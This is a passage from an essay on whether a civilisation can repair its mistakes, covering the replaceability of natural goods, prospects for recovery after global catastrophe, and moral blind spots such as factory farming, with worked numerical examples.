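Robert Elliot gives a different reason why a copy may be worth less than the original. In *Faking Nature* (1982), he considers a company that wants to mine sand dunes on Fraser Island, off the coast of Queensland, and promises to restore them afterwards. Elliot denies that a good enough restoration would make up for all the lost value. He compares the restored dunes to a forgery. A buyer who pays for a Vermeer and receives a perfect copy has grounds for complaint, even if nobody can see the difference. People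 value the dunes partly because natural processes formed them without human interference, and even an exact restoration would be made by engineers.

Greater skill therefore cannot remove Elliot's objection. He accepts, though, that restored dunes are better than an abandoned mine, and that naturalness is only one source of a landscape's value. His comparison with forgery is also questionable, because a Vermeer is valuable partly as a painter's achievement, and no one made the original dunes. Someone who sees no special value in natural origins will think Elliot has shown that the restored dunes differ from the originals, but not that they are worse.

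Defenders of replacement can say that what matters is the kind of thing or the welfare it supports. A new forest may shelter as many animals and please as many visitors as the old one. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers a compromise by treating historical significance as a source of value. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can then count the loss of the old forest's history as a bad result, even though the new forest would gain a different history.

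Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things with little value of their own, and losing them is painful. Westeren was attached to some tree stumps downstream, mistakenly believing they were the remains of Hopkins's poplars. The mistake did not make the stumps easier to part with. But if attachment is the whole explanation, the loss of the poplars will not last forever. People who grow up with the new poplars will become attached to those, and eventually nobody will be left who misses the old ones.

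Replacement is much harder to defend when what is lost is a person. If people mattered only for the welfare they enjoyed, parents who lost a child could make up for the loss, apart from their grief, by having another who was just as happy. Very few people believe this. So even someone who thinks every forest and painting has a substitute will probably agree that some goods do not, and that is enough to refute the strong version of the repair argument.

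### Substitutes for nature

Economists similarly disagree about whether manufactured goods can replace natural ones. Solow's argument that people may use up a resource if they invest in something equally useful belongs to "weak sustainability". Supporters of "strong sustainability" reply that people must also maintain natural capital separately, because machines often need natural resources to work on. The ecological economist Herman Daly gave the example of fishing, where more boats do not increase the catch once fish are scarce.

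A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let M be the amount of machinery, N the amount of nature, and output

Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/N).

If M and N are both 1, output is 1. If people use up a quarter of nature, so that N is 0.75, they can restore output to 1 by raising M to 1.5. But output always stays below 2N, however large M becomes, so once N has fallen to 0.5 or below, no amount of machinery can bring output back to 1. The dispute is largely about which parts of the economy work like this, and how close the limits are.

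The parts of nature that matter most here are "critical natural capital", which Paul Ekins and colleagues define in a 2003 *Ecological Economics* paper as natural capital that performs important environmental functions for which manufactured capital cannot substitute. The ozone layer is a strong candidate because nothing else shields the whole surface of the Earth from ultraviolet light. A particular oilfield is not, because people can get energy in other ways.

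Attempts to replace what nature provides have had mixed results. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat when the natural nitrate used as fertiliser ran out. Within about fifteen years, a factory in Germany was making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona, was less successful. Eight people sealed themselves inside in 1991 with miniature ecosystems to support them. Oxygen fell from about 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent in sixteen months, and the managers had to pump in more. Substitution is probably much easier for a single product with a known recipe, such as fertiliser, than for something that depends on many processes at once, such as a breathable atmosphere.

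Strong sustainability allows particular things to be replaced. If an artificial wetland filtered water as well as a natural one, supporters of strong sustainability would have no complaint about the filtering, though Cohen and Elliot might still object. Losing critical natural capital is also more than a value-specific mistake, because a civilisation whose people cannot feed themselves or breathe the air has lost some of its power, and so some of its ability to repair other things.

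### Restoring and compensating

Courts face a similar question when they decide whether a harm is irreparable. In Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the previous state of affairs, if the available remedies are not enough, or perhaps if outsiders cannot know whether they are enough. His examples include a soldier who loses the use of a leg, an extinct species and a killed child.

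Restoring a good means bringing it back, while compensating for its loss means providing something else that leaves people no worse off. Nobody can unburn a tonne of coal, but another fuel can heat the same houses. A soldier cannot regrow a leg, and a pension may make up for only part of the loss, although other people may be unable to tell how much. Parents whose child has died can have neither restoration nor compensation. A good can also be restored without compensating those who lost it, as when the silent civilisation restores its music too late for the people who lived without it.

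Condition 1 allows a good to be remade or replaced, so a loss counts against it only if people can neither restore the good nor adequately compensate for its loss. Whether compensation is adequate is hard to judge over long periods, because the people compensated may never have known the original. Hopkins made this point about his poplars: "After-comers cannot guess the beauty been." A later generation that is content without wild forests may have found something as good, or may simply not know what it is missing.

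Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs in one direction, so the word needs a narrower meaning to be useful. It may refer to losses so distinctive that other goods cannot make up for them, which Sunstein thinks fits extinction. It may also refer to lost flexibility, which he thinks fits climate change better. In the second sense, people have a reason to avoid an irreversible step even before they know whether they would regret it.

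### Waiting to learn

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that postponing an irreversible decision has extra value when people will know more later. They called this quasi-option value.

Suppose the owners of a wild valley can build on it now, which would bring benefits worth 8 at once and 10 later. Once they build, they can never restore it. If they leave it wild, it brings nothing now but will later prove to be worth either 30 or 0, with equal chance, depending for example on whether its plants contain valuable medicines. If they wait and the wild valley proves worthless, they can still build and collect the later benefit of 10.

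| Plan | If the valley proves worth 30 | If it proves worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Commit now to never building | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Wait, then decide | 30 | 10 | 20 |

If the owners have to decide now, they should build, because 18 is more than 15. If they can decide after learning what the valley is worth, they should leave it alone for now, because 20 is more than 18. The quasi-option value is 5, the difference between preserving the valley with a later choice (20) and without one (15). The owners choose the highest average, so the result doesn't depend on their being cautious or fond of wild places.

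The owners do need to be able to use what they learn. Brooks (2023) emphasises that a court can reconsider a preliminary order later, and argues that judges should therefore consider which order leaves them the better choice. In the valley, uncertainty alone would not justify waiting. Waiting would be better than building only if the owners had more than a 60 per cent chance of learning the truth in time.

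In this example, the best choice also depends on the owners' power to restore the valley. If they could restore it perfectly, they could build now, collect the 8, and restore the valley only if it proved to be worth 30. This plan averages 28 minus half the cost of restoration, because they would need to restore the valley only half the time. It is better than waiting if restoration costs less than 16. Even if Elliot is right that a restored valley is worth less than the original, building now would still be better if restoration were free and the restored valley were worth more than 14.

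Owners who accept the repair argument will therefore tend to build. If they are wrong about being able to restore the valley, they will end up with 18 on average when they could have had 20. So people can cause irreversible losses because they are confident they can repair them.

### Small parts of a long future

How much an irreplaceable good matters to the whole future depends partly on how long it would have lasted. Suppose an ancient forest would have provided 1 per cent of the world's value each year for another 10,000 years, and the future lasts a billion years with its value spread evenly. Losing the forest would then remove 0.01 × 10,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one ten-millionth, of the future's total value. If the forest would have lasted as long as the future itself, the loss would be 1 per cent, however long the future is.

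Most particular things are more like the first forest. Buildings fall down, paintings fade, and a mammal species typically lasts about a million years. Everybody now alive is irreplaceable and, unless medicine changes a great deal, will be dead in little more than a century. A very long future cannot get most of its value from things that would have disappeared near its beginning. This is the best reason to think that the weak version of the repair argument holds despite the losses in this section.

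Small permanent losses can still add up if they keep happening. If a civilisation irreversibly lost 0.1 per cent of its remaining potential every century, it would have about 37 per cent left after 100,000 years. The weak version therefore holds only if such losses are small and either are rare or become rarer as people grow more capable.

This reasoning also depends on adding up values. If a species is valuable in a way that no quantity of other goods can match, its extinction still matters however many other good things the future contains. Westeren argues that some things have irreplaceable value and that climate policy should prioritize preserving them. Likewise, someone who thinks that people have rights will deny that a killing matters less because billions of people will live later.

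Another difficulty arises if goods depend on each other, as machines and nature do in the formula above. Suppose the value of a future is the product of its freedom, beauty and knowledge. A future that entirely lacks one of these is then worth nothing, however much it has of the other two. Losing an entire kind of good would therefore be a disaster, although losing one painting would not.

People could probably recover many kinds of good even without a record of them. Early humans created music and stories with almost nothing to copy from, and as long as their descendants have similar minds, they can do so again. Humans did not create wild species or untouched landscapes, so they have much less reason to expect that they could replace them.

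## Can a civilisation that loses its power get it back?

The repair argument also depends on power surviving, or returning after a disaster. Condition 2 therefore fails only if the descendants of a ruined civilisation never rebuild what it lost. In their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish permanent catastrophes from recoverable ones. In their view, even a disaster that ruins a civilisation may not be permanent, as long as people survive, can restore enough of their capacities for a viable future, and keep or can regain real influence over that future.

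Rebuilding would take enough survivors, food, knowledge, accessible energy and metals, and institutions that let strangers cooperate. No global industrial civilisation has collapsed, so researchers have to judge these requirements from smaller disasters and general reasoning.

### Surviving the first years

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by a grant from the Forethought Foundation, asked whether three hypothetical catastrophes would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She assumed that food, water and power systems would fail worldwide, although she doubted this would happen in the mildest case.

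| Share of people killed at once | Other damage | Immediate survivors | People still alive after the hardest years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to buildings, roads or climate | 4 billion | Tens of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Major damage and severe cooling | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive damage and temporary cooling | 800,000 | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

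These are Rodriguez's judgements alone, and she calls them a first step. She spent five to ten hours researching how people would live without modern systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts.

Rodriguez's main argument is that humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. If n groups each have an independent probability p of dying out, the chance of extinction is pⁿ. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000, it is about 45 per cent, but Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would nearly always die out.

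The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a single cause, such as a disease that travellers carry everywhere, kills all the groups, then the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent however many groups there are. She expects most later troubles, such as droughts and storms, to be local. She also thinks that between 100 and 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of initial survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

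Survivors would first live on what was left in shops and warehouses. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez says that if half the world's people died, supermarket food would last the rest less than a week, and grain reserves perhaps another week or two. If 99 per cent died, there would be one-fiftieth as many survivors, so two weeks of grain would last them about two years. A deadlier disaster would therefore give survivors more time to learn to farm, though fewer of them would already know how.

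After a nuclear war, smoke in the atmosphere could make farming impossible across much of the world for up to ten years. Rodriguez expects people in less affected places, such as New Zealand, to get by on fish, seaweed and potatoes, but they would need the right skills. In the 1840s, more than a hundred members of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in a region where the Inuit lived well, because they did not know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez acknowledges the problem but points out that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who can feed themselves without supermarkets.

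So people would probably survive all three catastrophes. But humanity could survive as a few hundred fishing villages, with hardly any of the power that the repair argument depends on.

### Relearning industry

Rodriguez also released a draft in 2022 about whether survivors would rebuild technological civilisation, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She relies heavily on *The Knowledge* (2014), the scientist Lewis Dartnell's guide to rebuilding civilisation.

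The survivors' greatest advantage over their ancestors would be books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which about 700,000 are in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an alliance with a country that does. Damp would rot many books, but about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries. Rodriguez quotes Ord's account of James Conant, the president of Harvard, who watched the first nuclear test in 1945 and later asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of civilisation's most important records. The librarian made a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, but they gave it up, partly because they thought enough books would survive in university towns that nobody would bomb.

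Books are less useful for skills that people learn by practice. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific once lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete for centuries, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has modelled how this can happen. In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. On average they fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, by an amount that depends on β, so in a large group somebody is likely to do better than the teacher. Average skill changes in each generation by

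Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If α is 7 times β, a group needs about 600 learners to avoid losing the skill. If α is 9 times β, as it might be for a harder skill, the group needs about 4,500. Henrich designed the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, and archaeologists dispute how well it does so. The model does suggest that scattered villages could keep simple crafts and lose complicated ones, and that a larger population could then relearn them from books.

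Rodriguez argues that the most useful knowledge also tends to be the most widespread. There are far fewer brain surgeons than general practitioners, but survivors would have less need of brain surgery than of general medicine. People who remembered that germs cause disease could save many lives with soap, clean water and latrines.

Metals should be easier to obtain than they were the first time, because survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities before they had to mine any ore. They could also salvage tools. Engineers needed 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision screw, which is very hard to cut from scratch, but a survivor who found a good one could use it to make more.

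Energy is the more serious difficulty, because people have already burned much of the coal and oil that early industry could reach. Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle Mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as Great Britain produced in 1850, and its coal is close enough to the surface to reach without advanced technology. But that output depended on modern machines. Survivors with shovels would extract far less, and they would also have to transport it.

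Charcoal could replace some of the coal, and it burns hotter, but growing the wood for it takes a lot of land. If an acre of managed woodland yields two tons of dry wood a year, with about as much heat as one ton of coal, then replacing the 50 million tons of coal that Britain mined in 1850 would take 50 million acres, nearly the whole of Great Britain. Turning the wood into charcoal first would take even more. A small population in a forested country could smelt iron this way, but a population as large as today's could not replace its coal with wood.

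Survivors could also generate electricity from wind and rivers. During the war in Bosnia, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. The average European's way of life takes about 40,000, so a civilisation would need almost one windmill per person to live as Europeans do now, but it could restart its workshops with far fewer. Lack of fuel therefore seems more likely to slow a first recovery than to prevent it.

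### Working together again

Hiroshima is an encouraging example of how quickly people can restore order. The atomic bomb killed about a third of the population and destroyed or badly damaged 90 per cent of the buildings. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that trains were running by about the second day and telephones were working by the second or third. A bank reopened within days, although she believes the bomb had killed all its staff. She also said that sociologists who study hurricanes and tsunamis find very little looting or violence afterwards.

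But people in Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, which still had a government, railways and food supplies, however strained. Survivors of a global collapse would have no functioning country to turn to. Hiroshima is therefore evidence that people can cooperate after terrible losses, but much weaker evidence that they would rebuild without outside help.

Larger disasters are closer precedents, but there have been few of them. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, points out that the 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars each killed at most about 5 per cent of the world's people. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent, but it struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so there was less progress for it to interrupt. He compares humanity to a sapling whose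 gardener has hardly ever seen one. Even if the sapling survives losing 40 per cent of its branches, the gardener cannot be sure that it will grow into a great tree.

A civilisation that lost its technology could probably redevelop farming, but it is less clear that it could redevelop industry. People in several regions began farming independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age, whereas the industrial revolution happened only once. Song dynasty China produced blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some historians think the Chinese were unlucky, while others, such as Joel Mokyr, think industry also required the experimental scientific culture that developed in Europe. Other regions soon copied British industry, so nobody can tell whether they would eventually have industrialised on their own.

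Rodriguez uses these considerations to estimate how long recovery would take. She assumes that survivors would soon be farming again, if they ever stopped, and treats the conditions for industry as arising at random, after 10,000 years on average. This gives a 90 per cent chance that people industrialise between 500 and 30,000 years after they begin farming. She then guesses how much the inheritance from today's civilisation would speed up or slow the process.

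| Influence on recovery | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and culture | 5 | 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| Product | about 3 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined multipliers gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain industrialised unusually early, so that the average wait is 90,000 years, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

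Institutions make by far the largest difference, but Rodriguez calls her guess about their effect very speculative. If they neither helped nor hindered recovery, her best guess would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

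### Fewer people

Population size matters to recovery because a larger population has more inventors and more workers who can specialise. *Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at the charity evaluator CEARCH, compares three ways of predicting how many people there would be.

The simplest model of population growth fits modern countries badly. It assumes that a population grows until it runs short of resources, so the survivors of a catastrophe, with plenty of land, should return to their old numbers. But Canada and Australia have abundant resources and too few births to replace their populations, while women in Nigeria, a much poorer country, have about five children each.

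Another approach is to look at why people have children. A catastrophe would quickly change the economic reasons, because more children would die, contraceptives would become scarce and pensions would disappear. Attitudes would change more slowly. A woman who had planned to have one or two children would not want five just because industry had collapsed. If women had four surviving children each, the population would double every generation, growing from one billion to eight billion in three.

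The last model follows the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do and the population grows rapidly in between. *Population After a Catastrophe* predicts a smaller boom after a collapse than the one that followed 1800. Survivors would already prefer smaller families, and their birth rate would fall back to its present level sooner because books and leftover machinery would help them develop faster. The population would therefore probably peak well below the ten billion projected without a catastrophe. If people did not rebuild industry quickly and the population grew at the rates of the years 1000 to 1500, it would take about 2,000 years to grow from one billion to eight billion.

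Rodriguez gave Wiblin and Harris much shorter times, estimating that a population could recover from a 90 per cent loss in about 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, or about 240 years at the rate of early farming societies. But her 240-year estimate looks too optimistic for pre-industrial growth, because it requires growth of nearly 1 per cent a year, while eightfold growth in 2,000 years requires only about 0.1 per cent.

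A civilisation might regain its power even if its population never fully recovers. The world had about one billion people in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising, and about 2.5 billion in 1950, after scientists had built computers and nuclear reactors. But a smaller population could start shrinking before it had rebuilt advanced industry, and it would then have less time and fewer researchers to find a remedy.

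### Collapsing more than once

A civilisation that recovers once may collapse again. A Markov chain can model this by dividing history into stages, such as pre-industrial life, industry, possession of weapons that could destroy civilisation, and settlement of other stars, and assigning a probability to each move between them.

In a simplified version, a civilisation with dangerous weapons has a 30 per cent chance of reaching lasting safety, a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of collapse. After a collapse, it has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the dangerous stage. If these numbers never change, its chance P of eventually reaching safety satisfies

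P = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 × P.

The solution is a chance of about 65 per cent. A collapse immediately reduces the civilisation's chance by only a tenth of that, to about 59 per cent.

The result is different if each collapse makes the next recovery harder. Suppose that the chance of recovering is 90 per cent after the first collapse, 60 per cent after the second, 30 per cent after the third and zero after the fourth. The chance of eventually reaching safety is then about 53 per cent before the first collapse and 38 per cent just after it. The first collapse therefore reduces the civilisation's chance of reaching safety by more than a quarter, even though the civilisation is 90 per cent likely to recover from it.

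Such a decline is plausible because each civilisation would use up easily mined coal and phosphate and scatter some of its metals beyond recovery. But over thousands of years forests would grow back and some of the excess carbon dioxide would leave the air, which would help later attempts, and people who knew why their ancestors had failed might be more careful. If resources are the main limit, saving some easily mined coal could be more useful than speeding up the first recovery.

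Smaller setbacks can also raise the risk of collapse. If that risk is 0.2 per cent a year until people make their technology safe, a depression that delays this by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate repeated collapses in more detail. The technosphere is all of a civilisation's technology and its products. They are interested partly in the search for alien civilisations, because astronomers would be less likely to detect a civilisation that was inactive for much of its history. The simulation covers 1,000 years and has four steps:

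1. In each active year, technology T rises by a fixed amount r and the stock of resources R falls by a fixed amount δ.
2. The civilisation collapses if R reaches zero. It also has a probability h of collapsing each year because of some other disaster.
3. In a collapse, T falls to a fraction c_f of its previous level and R falls to zero.
4. After r_d inactive years, R returns to a fraction r_f of its original level R₀, and growth resumes.

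Blanco and her colleagues ran the simulation 200 times for each of ten scenarios, varying most of the numbers slightly. One scenario, "Living with the Land", describes a low-impact society with scarce resources. The society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then stays inactive for 100 years and recovers only 10 per cent of its resources, which is enough for another 24 years. If this cycle repeats until the 1,000 years are over, the society is active for 384 of them, or about 38 per cent. The average in the simulations is about the same.

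Seven of the ten scenarios collapse in every run and are active for between 38 and 91 per cent of the time. "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian world, collapses about ten times. "Transhumanism", in which people merge with their technology, avoids collapse in about two-thirds of runs. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" cannot collapse, because Blanco and colleagues set resource depletion and the risk of disaster to zero in both.

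In the model, the results usually depend most on how fast resources are depleted and what fraction of them is recovered. In "Living with the Land", raising the recovered fraction from 10 to 50 per cent would increase the active time to 600 years. How much technology survives makes almost no difference, but we can infer little about real civilisations from this, because technology in the model does not help people find resources, prevent disasters or recover from them.

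The simulation also assumes that every collapse ends in recovery, since some resources always return after the inactive period, so it provides no evidence about whether people would recover. It does show how a civilisation could recover repeatedly and still spend most of its time without much power, which would leave it little opportunity to repair anything else.

### Running out of time

A slow recovery fails if something destroys the survivors before they complete it. If the risk of such destruction is q in each century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 20 per cent, for example, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

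| Risk of ruin per century | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 3,700 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 69% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.03% |

Rodriguez's optimism depends on a risk close to the lowest in the table. She infers from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the chance of natural causes wiping out humans is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01 per cent per century. On that basis she puts the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

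This is reasonable for people who have lost their industry, because they could not build engineered viruses or thousands of nuclear weapons. The risk would rise as they regained their power. If they spent 30 centuries rebuilding at a risk of 0.01 per cent per century and then three centuries at 20 per cent, they would have about a 51 per cent chance of surviving, and nearly all the risk would come in the last three centuries.

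David Thorstad uses the same arithmetic in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) to question how much people gain by surviving one dangerous period. If the risk per century stays at q forever and every century is equally valuable, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − q)/q. At 20 per cent, it is only four. Removing all risk for one century would raise it to five, because the same danger would return afterwards. A civilisation that regains its power and again faces its old level of danger can therefore expect only a short future, and may not last long enough to repair its other mistakes.

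Many writers on existential risk reply that the danger is temporary and will fall once people settle other planets or learn to control their technology. Thorstad doubts that they have shown this. If these writers are right, recovery could restore most of a civilisation's future, provided people got through the dangerous period on the next attempt.

### The same power in different hands

People could also recover all their ancestors' technology and use it for different purposes. Beckstead argues that a catastrophe could damage the culture and institutions behind both scientific and social progress. Innovative science needs experienced researchers to train students and institutions to support them, and these are concentrated in relatively few places. If a disaster hit those places hardest, survivors elsewhere could keep using existing technology but might not be able to improve it much.

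The values of open societies may be just as vulnerable. Beckstead notes that the spread of democracy and religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and the advance of women's equality mostly happened in the last few centuries, and that historians disagree about what caused this progress. A catastrophe could shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones. A new culture might then spread worldwide and last, even if it eventually settled the stars.

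Beckstead also thinks that today's conditions are favourable by historical standards. If today's world is unusually democratic for one with such powerful technology, a fresh start would probably turn out worse, even if the catastrophe did not make people crueller. For example, if industrial civilisations scored 50 out of 100 on average for how open and humane they are, and ours scored 70, a civilisation that started again from nothing would score 20 points lower than ours on average. But nobody has seen another global industrial civilisation, so nobody knows whether ours is unusually good. Rodriguez also expects many institutions and values to survive, since some have lasted for centuries or even millennia. If she is right, survivors would not start entirely from nothing, though they might keep their ancestors' prejudices as well as their institutions.

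*Population After a Catastrophe* gives a more specific reason to expect different values. If people still prefer small families, the population will probably not return to its old level, so the worlds where it does are more likely to be those whose values have changed. Suppose one recovering world in five adopts values that favour large families, and 80 per cent of these worlds regain their former population, compared with only 5 per cent of the others. Then 80 per cent of the worlds that regain their population will have the new values. Those values might come from an authoritarian government or strict roles for women, but they might also come from a shared sense of responsibility for rebuilding.

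Beckstead considers several reasons why a catastrophe might improve the future. People might take the next danger more seriously, abandon some of the bad habits of modern life, such as its treatment of animals, or become wiser before they rebuild the most dangerous technologies. He replies that people tend to learn narrow lessons. The 1918 pandemic, for instance, prompted preparations for other pandemics but did little to prepare anyone for nuclear war. He thinks that modern life does more good than harm and that people could correct its faults with much less harm than a catastrophe would cause. He also expects the quality of the people and institutions in charge to matter more than extra decades of preparation, but admits that he has not fully justified his overall judgement.

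Defeat has sometimes improved a society's values. The American Civil War devastated the slaveholding South and ended slavery there, and Japan and West Germany became stable democracies after 1945. In all three cases, victorious outsiders with working industries and governments enforced the change. After a global collapse, no outside power would be left to do this.

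## Would people with the power to repair a mistake see it and want to?

A civilisation that keeps or regains its power still has to find its mistakes before it can correct them. Condition 3 of the repair argument has two separate requirements, that the people who hold power come to see a mistake and that they want to put it right. Hardly anybody in the silent civilisation sees that it has lost anything. But people can also know about a harm for generations and keep causing it because they would have to give something up to stop.

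### A mistake that power made larger

Industrial animal farming did not exist in 1900. It spread during the twentieth century, when vitamin supplements allowed farmers to keep chickens indoors all year, antibiotics kept crowded flocks alive, and artificial fertiliser helped grow the grain that fed them. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year by 2025, including about 200 million chickens a day.

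If these animals suffer and their suffering matters, people have used their growing power to make a mistake larger. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, thinks the suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Whether it does depends heavily on how much a chicken's misery counts. Chickens raised for meat usually live for about six weeks, so 200 million deaths a day mean that about 8 billion are alive at any moment, or roughly one for every person. If each chicken's misery counted for a hundredth as much as an average person's gain from modern life, the chickens would cancel 1 per cent of the gain, and if it counted for as much, they would cancel all of it. Laying hens, pigs and farmed fish would add to the suffering.

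Many people deny that farming animals is a mistake. Some think that animals' interests count for little beside people's. Others argue that farmed animals with tolerable lives benefit from being farmed, because they would not have been bred if people didn't eat them, though this is a better defence of good farms than of crowded ones. One reader of a blog post condemning factory farms, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, objects that vegan diets kill animals too, and that people can only make trade-offs. The reader accepts that people a century from now may see moral catastrophes in 2025, but denies that theirs would be the one true point of view.

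The dispute over factory farming raises a difficulty for the repair argument whichever side is right. If the critics are right, rich societies have kept expanding factory farming even though they have heard the case against it for decades and could afford to eat something else. If the defenders are right, many thoughtful and well-informed people see a terrible mistake where there is none, and would correct it if they had the power.

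Past reforms may also be a poor guide to cases like this one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress happened because the people who had been wronged protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do any of this, and neither can people who will never exist because an earlier generation chose a small population, or digital minds designed not to complain.

### Blind spots

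The blog post takes its title from the philosophy paper *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe* (Williams, 2015), which argues that our own society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without realising it. Williams's first argument is inductive. Most other societies have been unknowingly guilty of such wrongdoing, so ours probably is too. The Romans, for example, prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while keeping slaves and crucifying criminals.

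His other argument is that our practices could turn out to be horribly wrong in many different ways. Even if each possible mistake is unlikely, it may be likely that we are making at least one of them. If there were twenty possible mistakes, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one was real would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. It would be lower if one mistake being real made the others more likely to be real.

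Linch (2019) notes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* that Williams assumes moral objectivism (the view that some moral claims are true whatever a society believes) or something close to it. Someone who rejects objectivism can still worry that people today are doing things they would condemn if they thought harder or knew more.

A defender of the repair argument can use the inductive argument's own evidence in reply. We know that slavery was wrong because people came to see it and abolished it, so the historical record contains repairs as well as blind spots. But the record is biased, since it omits mistakes that nobody has ever noticed. People also judge the past by their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that history is bound to look like progress towards modern values to people who hold them, and that it would have looked like progress to the winners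 if it had gone some other way.

Williams thinks societies should treat the search for their own moral mistakes as an urgent priority. He also wants them to save resources and stay flexible so they can change their policies quickly once they find a mistake. The repair argument values power for a very similar reason, except that Williams doesn't expect societies to find their mistakes without deliberately looking for them.

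People who agree that something is badly wrong may also disagree about what it is. MacAskill lists what different groups would consider a moral catastrophe today, by which he means a large loss of value, whether or not anyone is to blame. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the loss of species and ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. If any of these groups gained the power to repair what it sees as the world's worst mistake, some of the others would consider the repair a disaster.

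### When one failure costs most of the value

So far the silent civilisation has lost 20 points out of 100, and a civilisation with a few such flaws would still be doing well. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to think that a single flaw could take away far more than 20 points. They ask what share of the futures in which humanity survives would come close to the best achievable future if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to reach it.

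They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible future" at 1. A best feasible future is one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, is worth more than 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future more than 0.5. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

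Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it at any time. Everyone is very happy and free, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still lack most of the value people could have achieved.

This could happen through a mistake about population. Suppose a society can support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each or 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, the larger population is worth 2,000 and the smaller 1,000. On a critical-level view, a person adds value only if their wellbeing is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. With a threshold of 3, the larger population is worth −1,000 and the smaller 700. A society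 that acted on the wrong view could lose most of the available value, or even make things worse than if nobody existed, and its members might be content in either case.

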